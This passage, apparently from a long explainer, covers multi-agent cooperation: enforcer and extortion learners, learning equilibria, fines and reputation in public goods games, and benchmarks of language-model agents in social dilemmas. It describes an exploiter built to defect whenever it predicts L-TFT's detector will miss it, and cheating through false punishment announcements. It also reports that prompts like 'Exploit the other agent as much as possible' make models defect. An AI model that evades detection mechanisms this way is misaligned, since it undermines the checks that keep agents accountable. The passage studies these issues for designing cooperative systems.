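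In a Markov game, the enforcer may have to wait several rounds to make the correction, since the next state may not allow it. McAvoy and colleagues therefore have the enforcer learn a second function that tracks corrections still to come. In each round, the enforcer checks how far its policy and this function are from satisfying the equation that guarantees equal payoffs, and adjusts both to reduce the error. The partner doesn't have to cooperate, or even learn, during this process. In one experiment, the enforcer met 100 random partners one after another in a Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.99. By the end, no partner could get a payoff far from the enforcer's, and the enforcer had in effect rediscovered tit-for-tat.

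It also found the best level of cooperation when agents could help to different degrees. In one game, mild help lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3, while full help lowered the helper's by 2.5 and raised the partner's by 4. Each agent therefore got 2 if both helped mildly, but only 1.5 if both helped fully. The enforcer aimed only for equal payoffs, but a selfish partner did best when both helped mildly, because no other equal outcome gave it a higher payoff.

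In another experiment, McAvoy and colleagues gave the enforcer a target that no policy can reach, which was for its payoff to fall short of 2 by twice as much as its partner's. The policy it learned didn't keep the payoffs on a line, but it still gave a selfish partner a reason to choose mild help. That is enough if the partner is certain to find its best reply. Exact equality matters more if learning may stop early, because it protects the enforcer while its partner is still learning. For example, both payoffs rise together when a partner learns against tit-for-tat, whereas an agent playing "win-stay, lose-shift" may see its payoff fall before its partner learns to cooperate and the payoff rises.

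One agent can therefore decide how the gains are divided, but not how large they are. If B always defects, an enforcer makes sure that both get 1. Equal payoffs are a sensible idea of fairness only when the agents are in similar positions, and McAvoy and colleagues study only such games. In the earlier cluster example, where the two firms could gain different amounts, an enforcer would insist on one of several disputed rules. The enforcer also has to see its partner's rewards as well as its own while it learns.

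### Choosing a learning algorithm as a move

An owner will choose an extortionist over an enforcer if that earns more reward. The choice of algorithm is therefore itself a game, which Clifton and Riché call the *learning game* in their paper *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Each owner submits a learning algorithm, and the owner's payoff is the average reward that the algorithm earns from then on. A *learning equilibrium*, a concept they credit to Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, which means that no owner could do better by submitting a different algorithm.

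This is a stricter test than whether two learners settle on an equilibrium of the game they are playing. Two naive learners settle on mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but either owner could have done better by submitting something else. Suppose each owner chooses between a naive learner, the extortionist with χ = 3, and tit-for-tat. In the long run they earn:

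| | B: naive learner | B: extortionist | B: tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: naive learner** | 1, 1 | 1.43, 2.29 | 2, 2 |
| **A: extortionist** | 2.29, 1.43 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A: tit-for-tat** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two tit-for-tat agents form a learning equilibrium, but so do an extortionist and a naive learner. The naive learner's owner would like to stop the extortion, but switching to either alternative would lower its payoff from 1.43 to 1. An owner should submit an extortionist if it expects to face naive learners, but not if it expects tit-for-tat. Owners therefore need to coordinate on which agents to submit, as they do on the choice of outcome, but they must do this before their agents start learning.

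Clifton and Riché propose that owners agree on a measure of total welfare and on a class of algorithms that learn to maximise it. Their *learning tit-for-tat* (L-TFT) agent then punishes any partner that isn't doing the same. Unlike amTFT, which trains its policies before it meets the partner, L-TFT learns during play. A partner's odd action may therefore be a defection or only a mistake by an honest learner that is still exploring. L-TFT handles this as follows:

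1. It trains one network to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and another to minimise its partner's reward.
2. It fits two models to the partner's actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the same sum and exploring at some unknown rate. The other can fit any behaviour.
3. After each episode of 20 steps, it compares how well the two models explain the partner's recent actions. If the cooperative model does clearly worse, it counts this as defection.
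4. It then punishes for one episode and announces that it is doing so, so that its partner doesn't mistake the punishment for a new defection.

A cutoff *q* sets how sensitive the comparison is. At *q* = 0.95, the agent punishes only when the cooperative model does worse in about 95 per cent of resamples of the data. Like a high threshold in amTFT, such a cautious test lets a partner cheat more before the agent punishes it.

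Clifton and Riché built an exploiter to take advantage of that leeway. It is given *q*, runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour, and takes a selfish action whenever it predicts that the test won't detect it. In both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, L-TFT with *q* = 0.95 still reached the best total payoff against this exploiter, as it did against a copy of itself. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter eventually predicted punishment and so cooperated. But it considered only the next test, and an exploiter that planned further ahead might do better, for instance by defecting mostly early on, when an honest learner would still be exploring a lot.

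An easier way to cheat is to announce a punishment in every episode. L-TFT doesn't punish a partner that announces it is carrying out a punishment, or count that partner's actions as evidence, so the partner could defect forever without being caught. To prevent this, L-TFT would have to check whether each announced punishment was deserved, which means judging its own past behaviour the way its partner would.

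## Keeping groups of more than two cooperating

Most of the methods described so far are for two agents. Suppose instead that five firms share the cluster, and each decides every week whether to contribute 1 unit to its upkeep. Every unit contributed produces 3 units of extra capacity, which all five firms share equally, including those that contributed nothing. This is a *public goods game*, the standard model of cooperation in groups, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses it to study language models.

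If all five firms contribute, each pays 1 and gets back 3, so it earns 2. If nobody contributes, each earns 0. A firm that stops contributing saves 1 but loses its 0.6 share of what that unit would have produced, so it gains 0.4 by free-riding, whatever the others do.

Grim trigger easily deters free-riding here. If everyone stops contributing forever after one firm free-rides, that firm gains 0.4 once but loses 2 in every later week, so contributing is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.4/2.4 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 in the standard two-agent example. With fifty firms and the same multiplier, a firm gets back only 0.06 of each unit it contributes, so free-riding gains it 0.94 and the threshold rises to about 0.32. That is still below 1/2, so impatience is not what makes cooperation hard to sustain in large groups.

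### Why withdrawing cooperation works badly in groups

With two agents, defecting as a punishment hurts only the partner, but in a larger group, a firm that stops contributing to the pool hurts all the others equally. When the five firms punish one free-rider this way, they lose a total of 10 a week, and 8 of that falls on the four that did nothing wrong. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups. Tit-for-tat also punishes the innocent, because if each firm contributes only when all the others did so the week before, one lapse leads every firm to stop contributing.

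Larger groups also make more mistakes. Suppose the firms misread each contributor as a free-rider in 1 per cent of weeks. A week passes without a false alarm with probability 0.99⁵ = 0.95 for five firms, but only 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 for fifty. Suppose also that the firms notice every real lapse, that all of them see the same misreading, and that they make no errors during a punishment. With δ = 0.99, the results are:

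| | Five firms | Fifty firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a false alarm | 20 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Shortest punishment that deters | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Average payoff per week, out of 2 | 1.91 | 1.12 |

Fifty firms need the longer, two-week punishment because an honest firm already faces a 39 per cent chance of punishment each week. Free-riding raises that chance by only 61 percentage points, so if contributions stop for just one week, a free-rider loses 0.86 on average, less than the 0.94 it gains. Two weeks are enough to deter free-riding, but the group then spends almost half its time in punishment even when no firm free-rides.

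### Fines, and who pays for them

A better approach is to penalize only the offender. Suppose any firm can cancel some of another firm's jobs, which takes 0.5 from the target and 0.2 from the firm that cancels them. One such penalty outweighs the 0.4 that a free-rider gains, and everyone else can keep contributing.

But somebody has to pay the 0.2. If the fine works, the offender's next contribution brings 0.6 to every firm, including those that left the fining to others. This is *second-order free-riding*, where an agent contributes but lets others bear the cost of punishing those that don't. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, withdrawing from cooperation gives up its benefits, while punishing free-riders keeps them but leaves the punishers worse off than cooperators who don't punish.

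A small group may be able to overcome this problem. If no other firm will punish the offender, a firm that spends 0.2 to get back 0.6 a week profits from doing so. With fifty firms, the fine has to be more than 0.94. A fine of 1 would cost the punisher 0.4 at the same rate, and the restored contribution would bring it only 0.06 a week. It would need seven weeks to recover its money, provided the offender didn't lapse again, and any of the 48 other firms could punish the offender instead.

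A threat that works costs nothing if nobody ever lapses, as with two agents and no errors. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, explain that agents that punish then earn exactly the same as agents that don't, but earn less once agents sometimes lapse by accident. If each of the five firms forgets to contribute one week in a hundred, a firm that fines every lapse pays an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.008 a week. Even with so small a difference, owners who keep copying the agent with the best results will gradually get rid of the punishers, and free-riding then becomes profitable again.

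*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists several of the many remedies theorists have proposed, including letting agents opt out of the group and having them interact only with neighbours. The penal codes described earlier solve the problem by also treating failure to punish as an offence, but this requires agents to know who punished whom.

### Reputations that record who punished

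*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) models agents that meet in random pairs. One agent can help the other, fine it or do nothing. Everyone else watches and then labels the first agent good or bad, based on what it did and the other agent's label. Without the other agent's label, observers couldn't tell a deserved fine from an attack.

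Ohtsuki and colleagues tested all 64 labelling rules of this kind with nine ways of behaving. They looked for combinations in which agents help good partners and no agent gains by behaving differently. In the combinations that met these conditions, agents either do nothing for bad partners or fine them. Fining meets the conditions only if the labelling rule marks an agent as bad whenever it does nothing, even if its partner was bad. An agent that leaves the punishing to others can then be fined itself, which removes the advantage of second-order free-riding.

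The amount of information this takes is easy to calculate. Let helping cost *c* and give the partner *b*, and let fining cost *k* and take *f* from the partner. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, following the rule raises an agent's chance of a good label by *q* = 1 − 2μ. When agents fine bad partners, a good label is worth *b* + *f* at the next meeting, because it brings help instead of a fine. Agents are therefore willing both to help and to punish if

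*q*(*b* + *f*) > max(*c*, *k*).

When agents only refuse to help bad partners, a good label is worth just *b* and agents lose nothing by refusing, so the condition is *qb* > *c*.

In one of Ohtsuki and colleagues' examples, *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *f* = 2. Refusing help then sustains cooperation if observers get fewer than 25 per cent of labels wrong, and fining does so up to 37.5 per cent. But mistakes are more expensive with fines. Even if everyone follows the rule, a fraction μ of the agents have a bad label they don't deserve. Meeting one of them wastes 2.5 when agents fine and nothing when they only refuse to help, while each meeting with a good agent produces 1. The average total payoff per meeting is:

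| Share of wrong labels | Refusing help | Fining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 26% | cooperation fails | 0.09 |
| 34% | cooperation fails | −0.19 |

Fining is the best choice only when observers mislabel between 25 and about 29 per cent of actions. Above that range, the agents would do better if nobody cooperated or punished. Raising the fine to 2.5 eliminates this range, because each wrongly labelled agent loses more.

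These figures are for the case where everyone has the same opinion of each agent. If each agent keeps its own list of opinions, separate errors make the lists increasingly different, which can destroy cooperation. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, agents that compared opinions often enough could still cooperate. As in repeated games, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under any labelling rule.

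An agent gives up less by refusing help than by fining, but the five firms can't withhold the extra capacity from just one free-rider. Panchanathan and Boyd get around this by following the decision to contribute to the pool with a period of mutual aid. In each round, one random agent is in need, and each of the others can help it. Agents called *shunners* contribute to the pool and help anyone in good standing. An agent that didn't contribute is permanently in bad standing. One that contributed but failed to help somebody in good standing can regain its own good standing by helping later.

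For the firms, suppose that mutual aid lasts five rounds on average and that each helper pays 1 to give 2. Taking account of the help it gives, a firm in good standing gains 0.8 a round, or 4 in total. A free-rider saves 0.4 on the pool and loses the 4. Nobody has to pay for the punishment either, because a firm that shuns a free-rider saves the 1 it would have spent on helping. Accidental lapses now favour the punishers, since agents that help everyone waste help on agents in bad standing. (The group as a whole still loses, because each refusal saves one firm 1 but costs another 2.)

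This scheme has three weaknesses that matter to a designer:

- Every agent must know the full history of every other. Panchanathan and Boyd call this assumption essential, and they don't analyse what happens when agents disagree about who cooperated.
- The threat works whether or not the pool is worth paying for. If each unit produced only half a unit of capacity, contributing would cost a firm 0.9 and make the group poorer, but the firm would still pay to avoid losing 4.
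- A few shunners can't spread through a group that practises mutual aid but ignores the pool. They refuse to help agents that didn't contribute, and those agents see only a refusal to help and shun them in return. The designers would probably have to introduce the rule for all agents at once.

A reply in *Nature*, *Human cooperation*, questioned whether Panchanathan and Boyd had solved second-order free-riding. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that tracking reputations also takes effort, so agents can free-ride on that too by acting on labels that others worked to produce. As a remedy, it explores making everyone pay for the assessment in advance, which exposes those that don't. On a shared cluster, the operator could keep the reputation records and charge every firm a fee for them. A later section covers tests of reputation with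 language models.

### Learning whom to fine and when to stop

Even with good records, an agent has to recognise an offence and decide how large a fine it deserves. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues have agents learn part of this. Their method, APC, works as follows:

1. **Detect harm.** For each other agent, the punisher trains a network that takes in what the punisher sees and what the remaining agents are doing. The network learns to put high probability on the actions that would lower the punisher's reward most. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
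2. **Scale the fine.** The most harmful action gets the full fine *f*, and costs the punisher *k*. For a lesser offence, both amounts shrink in proportion to the network's probabilities.
3. **Stop if it doesn't work.** The punisher divides time into windows and checks after each one whether the other agent defects less than before. Its chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed. If six windows out of ten were failures, it punishes 40 per cent of defections. Windows with almost no defection count as successes.

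In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine. One that contributed 0.1 received 79 per cent of the fine, one that contributed 0.2 received 70 per cent, and one that contributed everything was not fined.

In the five-agent game, the fine needed for deterrence follows from a short calculation. Suppose the other agents each contribute with probability *p*. An agent expects 2.4*p* from their contributions whatever it does. If it contributes, it also gets 0.6 of its own unit back and pays 1. If it doesn't, each of the four others fines it *f*. What it spends on punishing others is the same in both cases and cancels out. Contributing is therefore better if

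0.6 − 1 > −4*f*, which means *f* > 0.1.

This shows that learning pushes each agent towards contributing as long as all four others reliably punish free-riding, though Tang and colleagues present it as a proof that APC agents converge to mutual cooperation. In their simulations, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only when the cost to the punisher was at most 0.4. The cost therefore matters while agents are still learning, although it drops out of the inequality.

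Tang and colleagues then tested APC in Coins and three other games on grids. In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points and all four agents gain 6, so each would rather another agent did the clearing. In the stag hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other to catch a stag worth 10 points between them. In Foraging, some of the twelve agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1.

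APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than agents trained with any rival method. They also got nearly the best possible result in clearing snow, hunted stags, and left the forbidden berries unpicked. The strongest rival, D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards, did well in the first three games but worse than ordinary selfish learners in Foraging. The stag hunt is the weakest test of deterrence, because an agent that expects help does better by hunting the stag even without a threat of punishment.

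To find out which parts of the method matter, Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a random network, and separately fixed the chance of punishing at 1. The total rewards were:

| | Full method | Random detector | Always punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.628 | 0.010 | 24.617 |
| Snowdrift | 119.618 | 31.804 | 119.458 |
| Stag hunt | 18.960 | 0.014 | 18.959 |
| Foraging | 439.283 | 60.645 | 438.760 |

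The detector is clearly essential, but the adaptive probability that gives the method its name made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues explain that agents trained together soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish whether or not the probability adapts. But the table also couldn't have shown much of a saving, because it counts only rewards from the game and leaves out both the fines and what punishers gave up to impose them. This omission is serious because the method is meant to reduce the losses from punishing. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* notes that among people, punishment makes groups less efficient at first, and its benefits take many interactions to make up for the losses.

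The adaptive probability did make a visible difference with partners that follow a fixed rule. Against an agent that always defects, APC gradually stopped punishing, while the version without this feature carried on. This avoids wasting punishment on a partner that can't learn, but a partner that can learn might exploit it. In the public goods game, Tang and colleagues set the fine at 0.7, so four punishers take 2.8 from a free-rider that gains 0.4. Free-riding becomes worthwhile again once the chance of punishment falls below one in seven. An agent that never gives in would reach that point after about nine windows. The learning partners that Tang and colleagues tested moved towards cooperation, but none of them planned to outlast the fines.

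More importantly, the study doesn't show that a selfish agent would choose to punish. APC agents learn how to act in the game, but the algorithm decides when they fine others and reduces their reward for doing so. With a fine of 0.7, one punisher is enough to deter a free-rider. An owner who switched off punishment in its agent would avoid that reduction and lose nothing, provided one other owner left it on. Second-order free-riding would then return in the owners' choice of algorithm. When Tang and colleagues made punishing an ordinary action in several rival methods, agents that learned independently mostly failed to use it to bring about cooperation, which suggests that the problem is real. APC therefore suits a single developer that controls all the agents, or a group of owners that can check that each agent punishes.

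The detector also checks for harm to the punisher rather than for breaches of an agreement, so APC might fine a firm that took a free slot another firm wanted, even though it broke no rule. Tang and colleagues say they have tested the method only in fairly simple environments.

### Computing threats for three or more agents

In the public goods game, the harshest threat is obviously that everyone will stop contributing, which leaves nobody with more than 0. In other games, the designer has to compute the harshest threat. The FolkEgal algorithm does this quickly for two agents. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that computing it for three or more agents is *NP-hard*, meaning that a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

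The proof turns a puzzle about colouring maps into a punishment. The puzzle uses a network of *n* points, some joined by lines. Two punishers each secretly name a point and one of three colours. Their victim picks one punisher and guesses which point that punisher named. The victim scores 1 if the guess is right. It also scores 1 if the punishers contradict each other, either by giving the same point different colours or by giving two joined points the same colour.

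If the network's *n* points can be coloured with three colours so that no joined points match, the punishers can memorise such a colouring and each name a random point with its colour. They never contradict each other, and the victim scores 1/*n* on average. If no such colouring exists, they sometimes contradict each other, and the victim can get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). With four points, that is 0.25 in the first case and at least 0.27 in the second. Computing the victim's security value accurately would therefore reveal whether the colouring exists, which is NP-hard to decide.

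Borgs and colleagues also rule out a general method for finding some other equilibrium without computing the harshest punishment. They take any one-round game and add an observer, who points at one player and names a different action that player could have taken. The player pays the observer the difference if that action would have earned the player more, and the observer pays the player if it would have earned less. The observer can make a profit unless the players are in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so in every equilibrium of the repeated game, they must play such an equilibrium in each round. Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game with two, which is believed to be intractable.

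This also limits the learning equilibria of the last section. If Borgs and colleagues' assumption about hard problems is right, no efficient learning algorithm can be a best reply to copies of itself in every game with three or more agents.

But these results are about the worst case. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that programs can often solve such games quickly in practice. Borgs and colleagues also identify an easier class of games, in which there are few actions and only the number of agents taking each one matters. Computers can efficiently approximate the harshest punishment in these games, which include the public goods game. Choosing routes through a congested network is closer to what many software agents do, but it falls outside this class, and Borgs and colleagues prove that computing the punishment is hard there too.

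In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its implications. The proof assumes that a deviating agent has unlimited computing power and that agents have no private memory. Halpern and colleagues show how to compute an approximate equilibrium efficiently for any fixed number of agents, provided the agents can remember secrets and none can break standard encryption.

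The key is to let the punishers coordinate. In the colouring game, two punishers that share a secret source of random numbers can both name the same random point and the colour red. They never contradict each other, and the victim scores 1/*n* whether or not a colouring exists. In general, computing the best coordinated punishment is a routine optimisation problem. The difficulty is that the culprit sees every action, so the punishers can't agree openly on what to do. Halpern and colleagues' agents solve this in three phases:

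1. They repeat an agreed sequence of actions until somebody deviates.
2. The other agents use their actions as a code, with some standing for 0 and the rest for 1. They publish encryption keys this way, and one of them sends the others an encrypted random number.
3. Each punisher feeds this number into the same generator, which produces a sequence that looks random to the culprit. They use it to coordinate their punishment.

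In the first version, the punishment lasts forever, a threat that may not be credible. In the second, the agents punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed sequence. They also use new keys for each punishment, so a culprit that guesses one secret can't benefit from it for long.

This makes the threat believable in a weaker sense than the restarting punishments described earlier, because nobody punishes an agent that refuses to help punish. Instead, the agents are so patient that a few rounds hardly affect their total payoff, and Halpern and colleagues count a policy as good enough if no other would earn noticeably more. A punisher that cared about small differences would still prefer to skip its turn.

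The agents might need to be extremely patient. If each action carries one bit, sending a 2,048-bit key takes 2,048 rounds, and the culprit goes unpunished until then. If it gained 1 in each of those rounds and lost 1 in every round afterwards, δ would have to be at least about 0.9997 to deter it. Agents that can send private messages outside the game would avoid most of this delay. Designers could also give each agent's possible punishers a shared secret number before play begins.

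## Testing the approach on language-model agents

Developers built or trained most of the agents in the last few sections for one game. A language model can instead read the rules of a game it has never played, including any arrangement for rewards and punishments, and choose an action. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses this ability to compare how well the same models cooperate under different arrangements.

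### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5, a public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 1.5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with a second agent, and the second decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does.

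The prompt told each model to maximise its own total points. It didn't name the game, and it labelled the actions neutrally instead of calling them "cooperate" and "defect". The models faced each game with no arrangement at all and under five arrangements:

- Under *repetition*, the same agents keep playing with δ = 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- Under the *simple reputation record*, agents get new partners every round and see what each partner did in its last three rounds.
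- The *full reputation record* also shows what those earlier partners had done before, which can help an agent tell a deserved punishment from an unprovoked defection.
- With a *mediator*, each model proposes one, all of them vote, and each then decides whether to let the winning mediator act for it.
- With a *contract*, the models propose and vote in the same way, and the payments apply only if everyone signs.

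Every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement, except in the reputation tests, which mixed all the models together. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Repeated games ran for 15 rounds, and later rounds counted for less in the average, according to δ.

### Results by arrangement and game

Tewolde and colleagues scale the payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. In the standard example, an average payoff of 1.77 becomes 0.77. They report the averages in the last column and the payoffs for each game, on the same scale, in the other columns.

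| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | **0.07** |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | **0.59** |
| Simple reputation record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | **0.32** |
| Full reputation record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | **0.23** |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | **0.70** |
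| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | **0.80** |

Without an arrangement, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in just a fifth or so of public goods games. The arrangements therefore account for nearly all of the cooperation in the table.

Contracts were the only arrangement that worked well in every game. Once everyone has signed it, a good contract makes cooperating each agent's best action whatever the others do, so a model doesn't have to predict its partners' choices. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts did this. With mediators, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best choice. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 with mediators, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and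 both Gemini configurations averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. Contracts therefore outperformed mediators mostly because of the weaker models.

Under contracts, total payoffs were high but unevenly divided. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other models paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

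### Letting the better models spread

Owners would probably replace a model that keeps losing, so Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection. All six configurations start with an equal share of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, configurations that earn more than average against the current population gain share, and the others lose it.

Without any arrangement, selection removed the cooperators and the average fell to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. The test couldn't cover reputation because it needs a payoff for each pairing of models, which the reputation games don't provide. Under the other three arrangements, models that could be exploited or that played erratically died out, and the remaining models cooperated with each other. Doing well at the start didn't guarantee survival. In one public goods example with contracts,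 Qwen was second best in the mixed population but second worst by the end.

This is encouraging, especially for repetition, which needs no mediator or enforceable contract. But the simulation only selects among six existing configurations. A rival owner could train a model to exploit the survivors, much as the extortionists in the section on learning exploited naive learners. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

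### Incentives or familiar play

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these arrangements can sustain cooperation. The equilibrium is subgame perfect in every case except the simple reputation record, for which they prove only a Nash equilibrium, a weaker result. For repetition and the full record, the proof of subgame perfection assumes that agents see the whole history. When agents see only the last few rounds, as in the experiments, they prove only a Nash equilibrium for these two as well. The limited history makes no difference to grim trigger in the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, because both agents defect once they see a defection, so there is always a recent defection to see.

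The models' behaviour doesn't follow the theory closely. The full record supports the stronger guarantee, but the models cooperated less when given the full record than when given the simple one. With both records, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A reputation system can't work if a good record makes others less willing to cooperate with the agent that earned it.

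Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation pays 2:

| Average payoff | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Simple reputation record | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Full reputation record | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

Repetition worked about equally well at every δ. This is consistent with sound reasoning, because all three values are above grim trigger's threshold of 1/2. The reputation results are harder to explain, because a higher δ makes a good record more valuable, but the models cooperated most when δ was lowest.

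Comparing the four games gives a stronger reason for doubt. The deterrence condition says how patient agents must be for grim trigger to sustain full cooperation in each:

| | Lowest δ that grim trigger needs | Score under repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is hardest to sustain, and badly in the Traveler's Dilemma, where it is easiest. In the latter, an agent that undercuts a partner naming 5 gains 1, then loses 3 in every later round. Cooperation was possible at δ = 0.8 in all four games, so the models weren't making an outright mistake when they defected, but the strength of the incentive evidently didn't decide how they played. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do well in the Prisoner's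 Dilemma because it is simple or appears often in their training text.

The models' stated reasons are more encouraging. GPT-5.2 labelled each piece of reasoning by the justifications it contained, using 15 categories. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. When games were repeated or players had reputations, the models also often mentioned influencing their partners. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand why cooperating can serve a selfish goal.

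The models' written reasoning is weak evidence. They had been prompted to maximise their points, so it is no surprise that they wrote about doing so. They had also been told that other players would see their actions and might respond, which could explain why they mentioned influence. The judge was one of the models under test. A model can also write a sound justification for a choice it would have made anyway. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) takes a more direct approach by examining the internal workings of a small open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, while it plays fixed opponents.

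### The policies of five models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per situation. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and labelled the actions L and R. This method covers every possible situation, whereas a record of play shows only how a model responded to those that happened to arise.

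All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Gemini always cooperated in the first round (Gemini did so 41 times). They differed in how they handled a breakdown. The table shows how many times out of 50 four of them cooperated:

| | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
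| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly. Gemini's resembled *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Claude followed *Forgiver*, a policy that retaliates once and then cooperates again. GPT-5's behavior was between Gemini's and Claude's, and it cooperated 27 times after it alone had defected.

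Forgiver is slightly too forgiving. A partner that always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so the partner gains from defecting if it discounts the future at all. At δ = 0.5, defecting is worth 7.33, compared with 6 for cooperating. Claude's answers nevertheless did best when Pal and colleagues ran tournaments between the models' policies, winning 12 of the 15 tournaments that included games between copies. As in the selection test, no entry was designed to exploit the winner.

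Pal and colleagues then told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, using values equivalent to δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Claude stayed with Forgiver throughout. Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, whether that probability was 1 per cent or 50. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as δ fell, which is the direction theory predicts, though neither model's policy was a Nash equilibrium. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier work, in which models cooperated at high rates that hardly depended on δ. Among people playing these games, δ influences cooperation more than any other factor.

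The models responded more to payoffs. When Pal and colleagues gradually raised the gain from defecting, all except Claude cooperated less overall, although the decline was not always steady.

The models also played each other for exactly ten rounds. Four of the five cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. None of them reasoned backwards from the last round to defecting earlier. This helps cooperation for now, but a designer shouldn't rely on it, since GPT-5 had already taken the first step of that reasoning.

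The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Adding "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, while "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Even "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to defect nearly all the time. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models the same goal, yet GPT-4o earned 1.75 a round in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, more than the 1.4 that constant defection against tit-for-tat would have earned. They let GPT-4o reason before it answered and reminded it that partners might react, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. Either difference could explain the different results.

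Newer models also depend heavily on instructions. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The table gives the cooperation rate when two strategies by the same model met:

| | Two neutral strategies | Aggressive against cooperative | Two aggressive strategies |
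|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88% | 3% | 1% |

An owner who asks for an aggressive agent will thus usually get one, but how aggressive it is depends on the model.

### When a longer memory makes things worse

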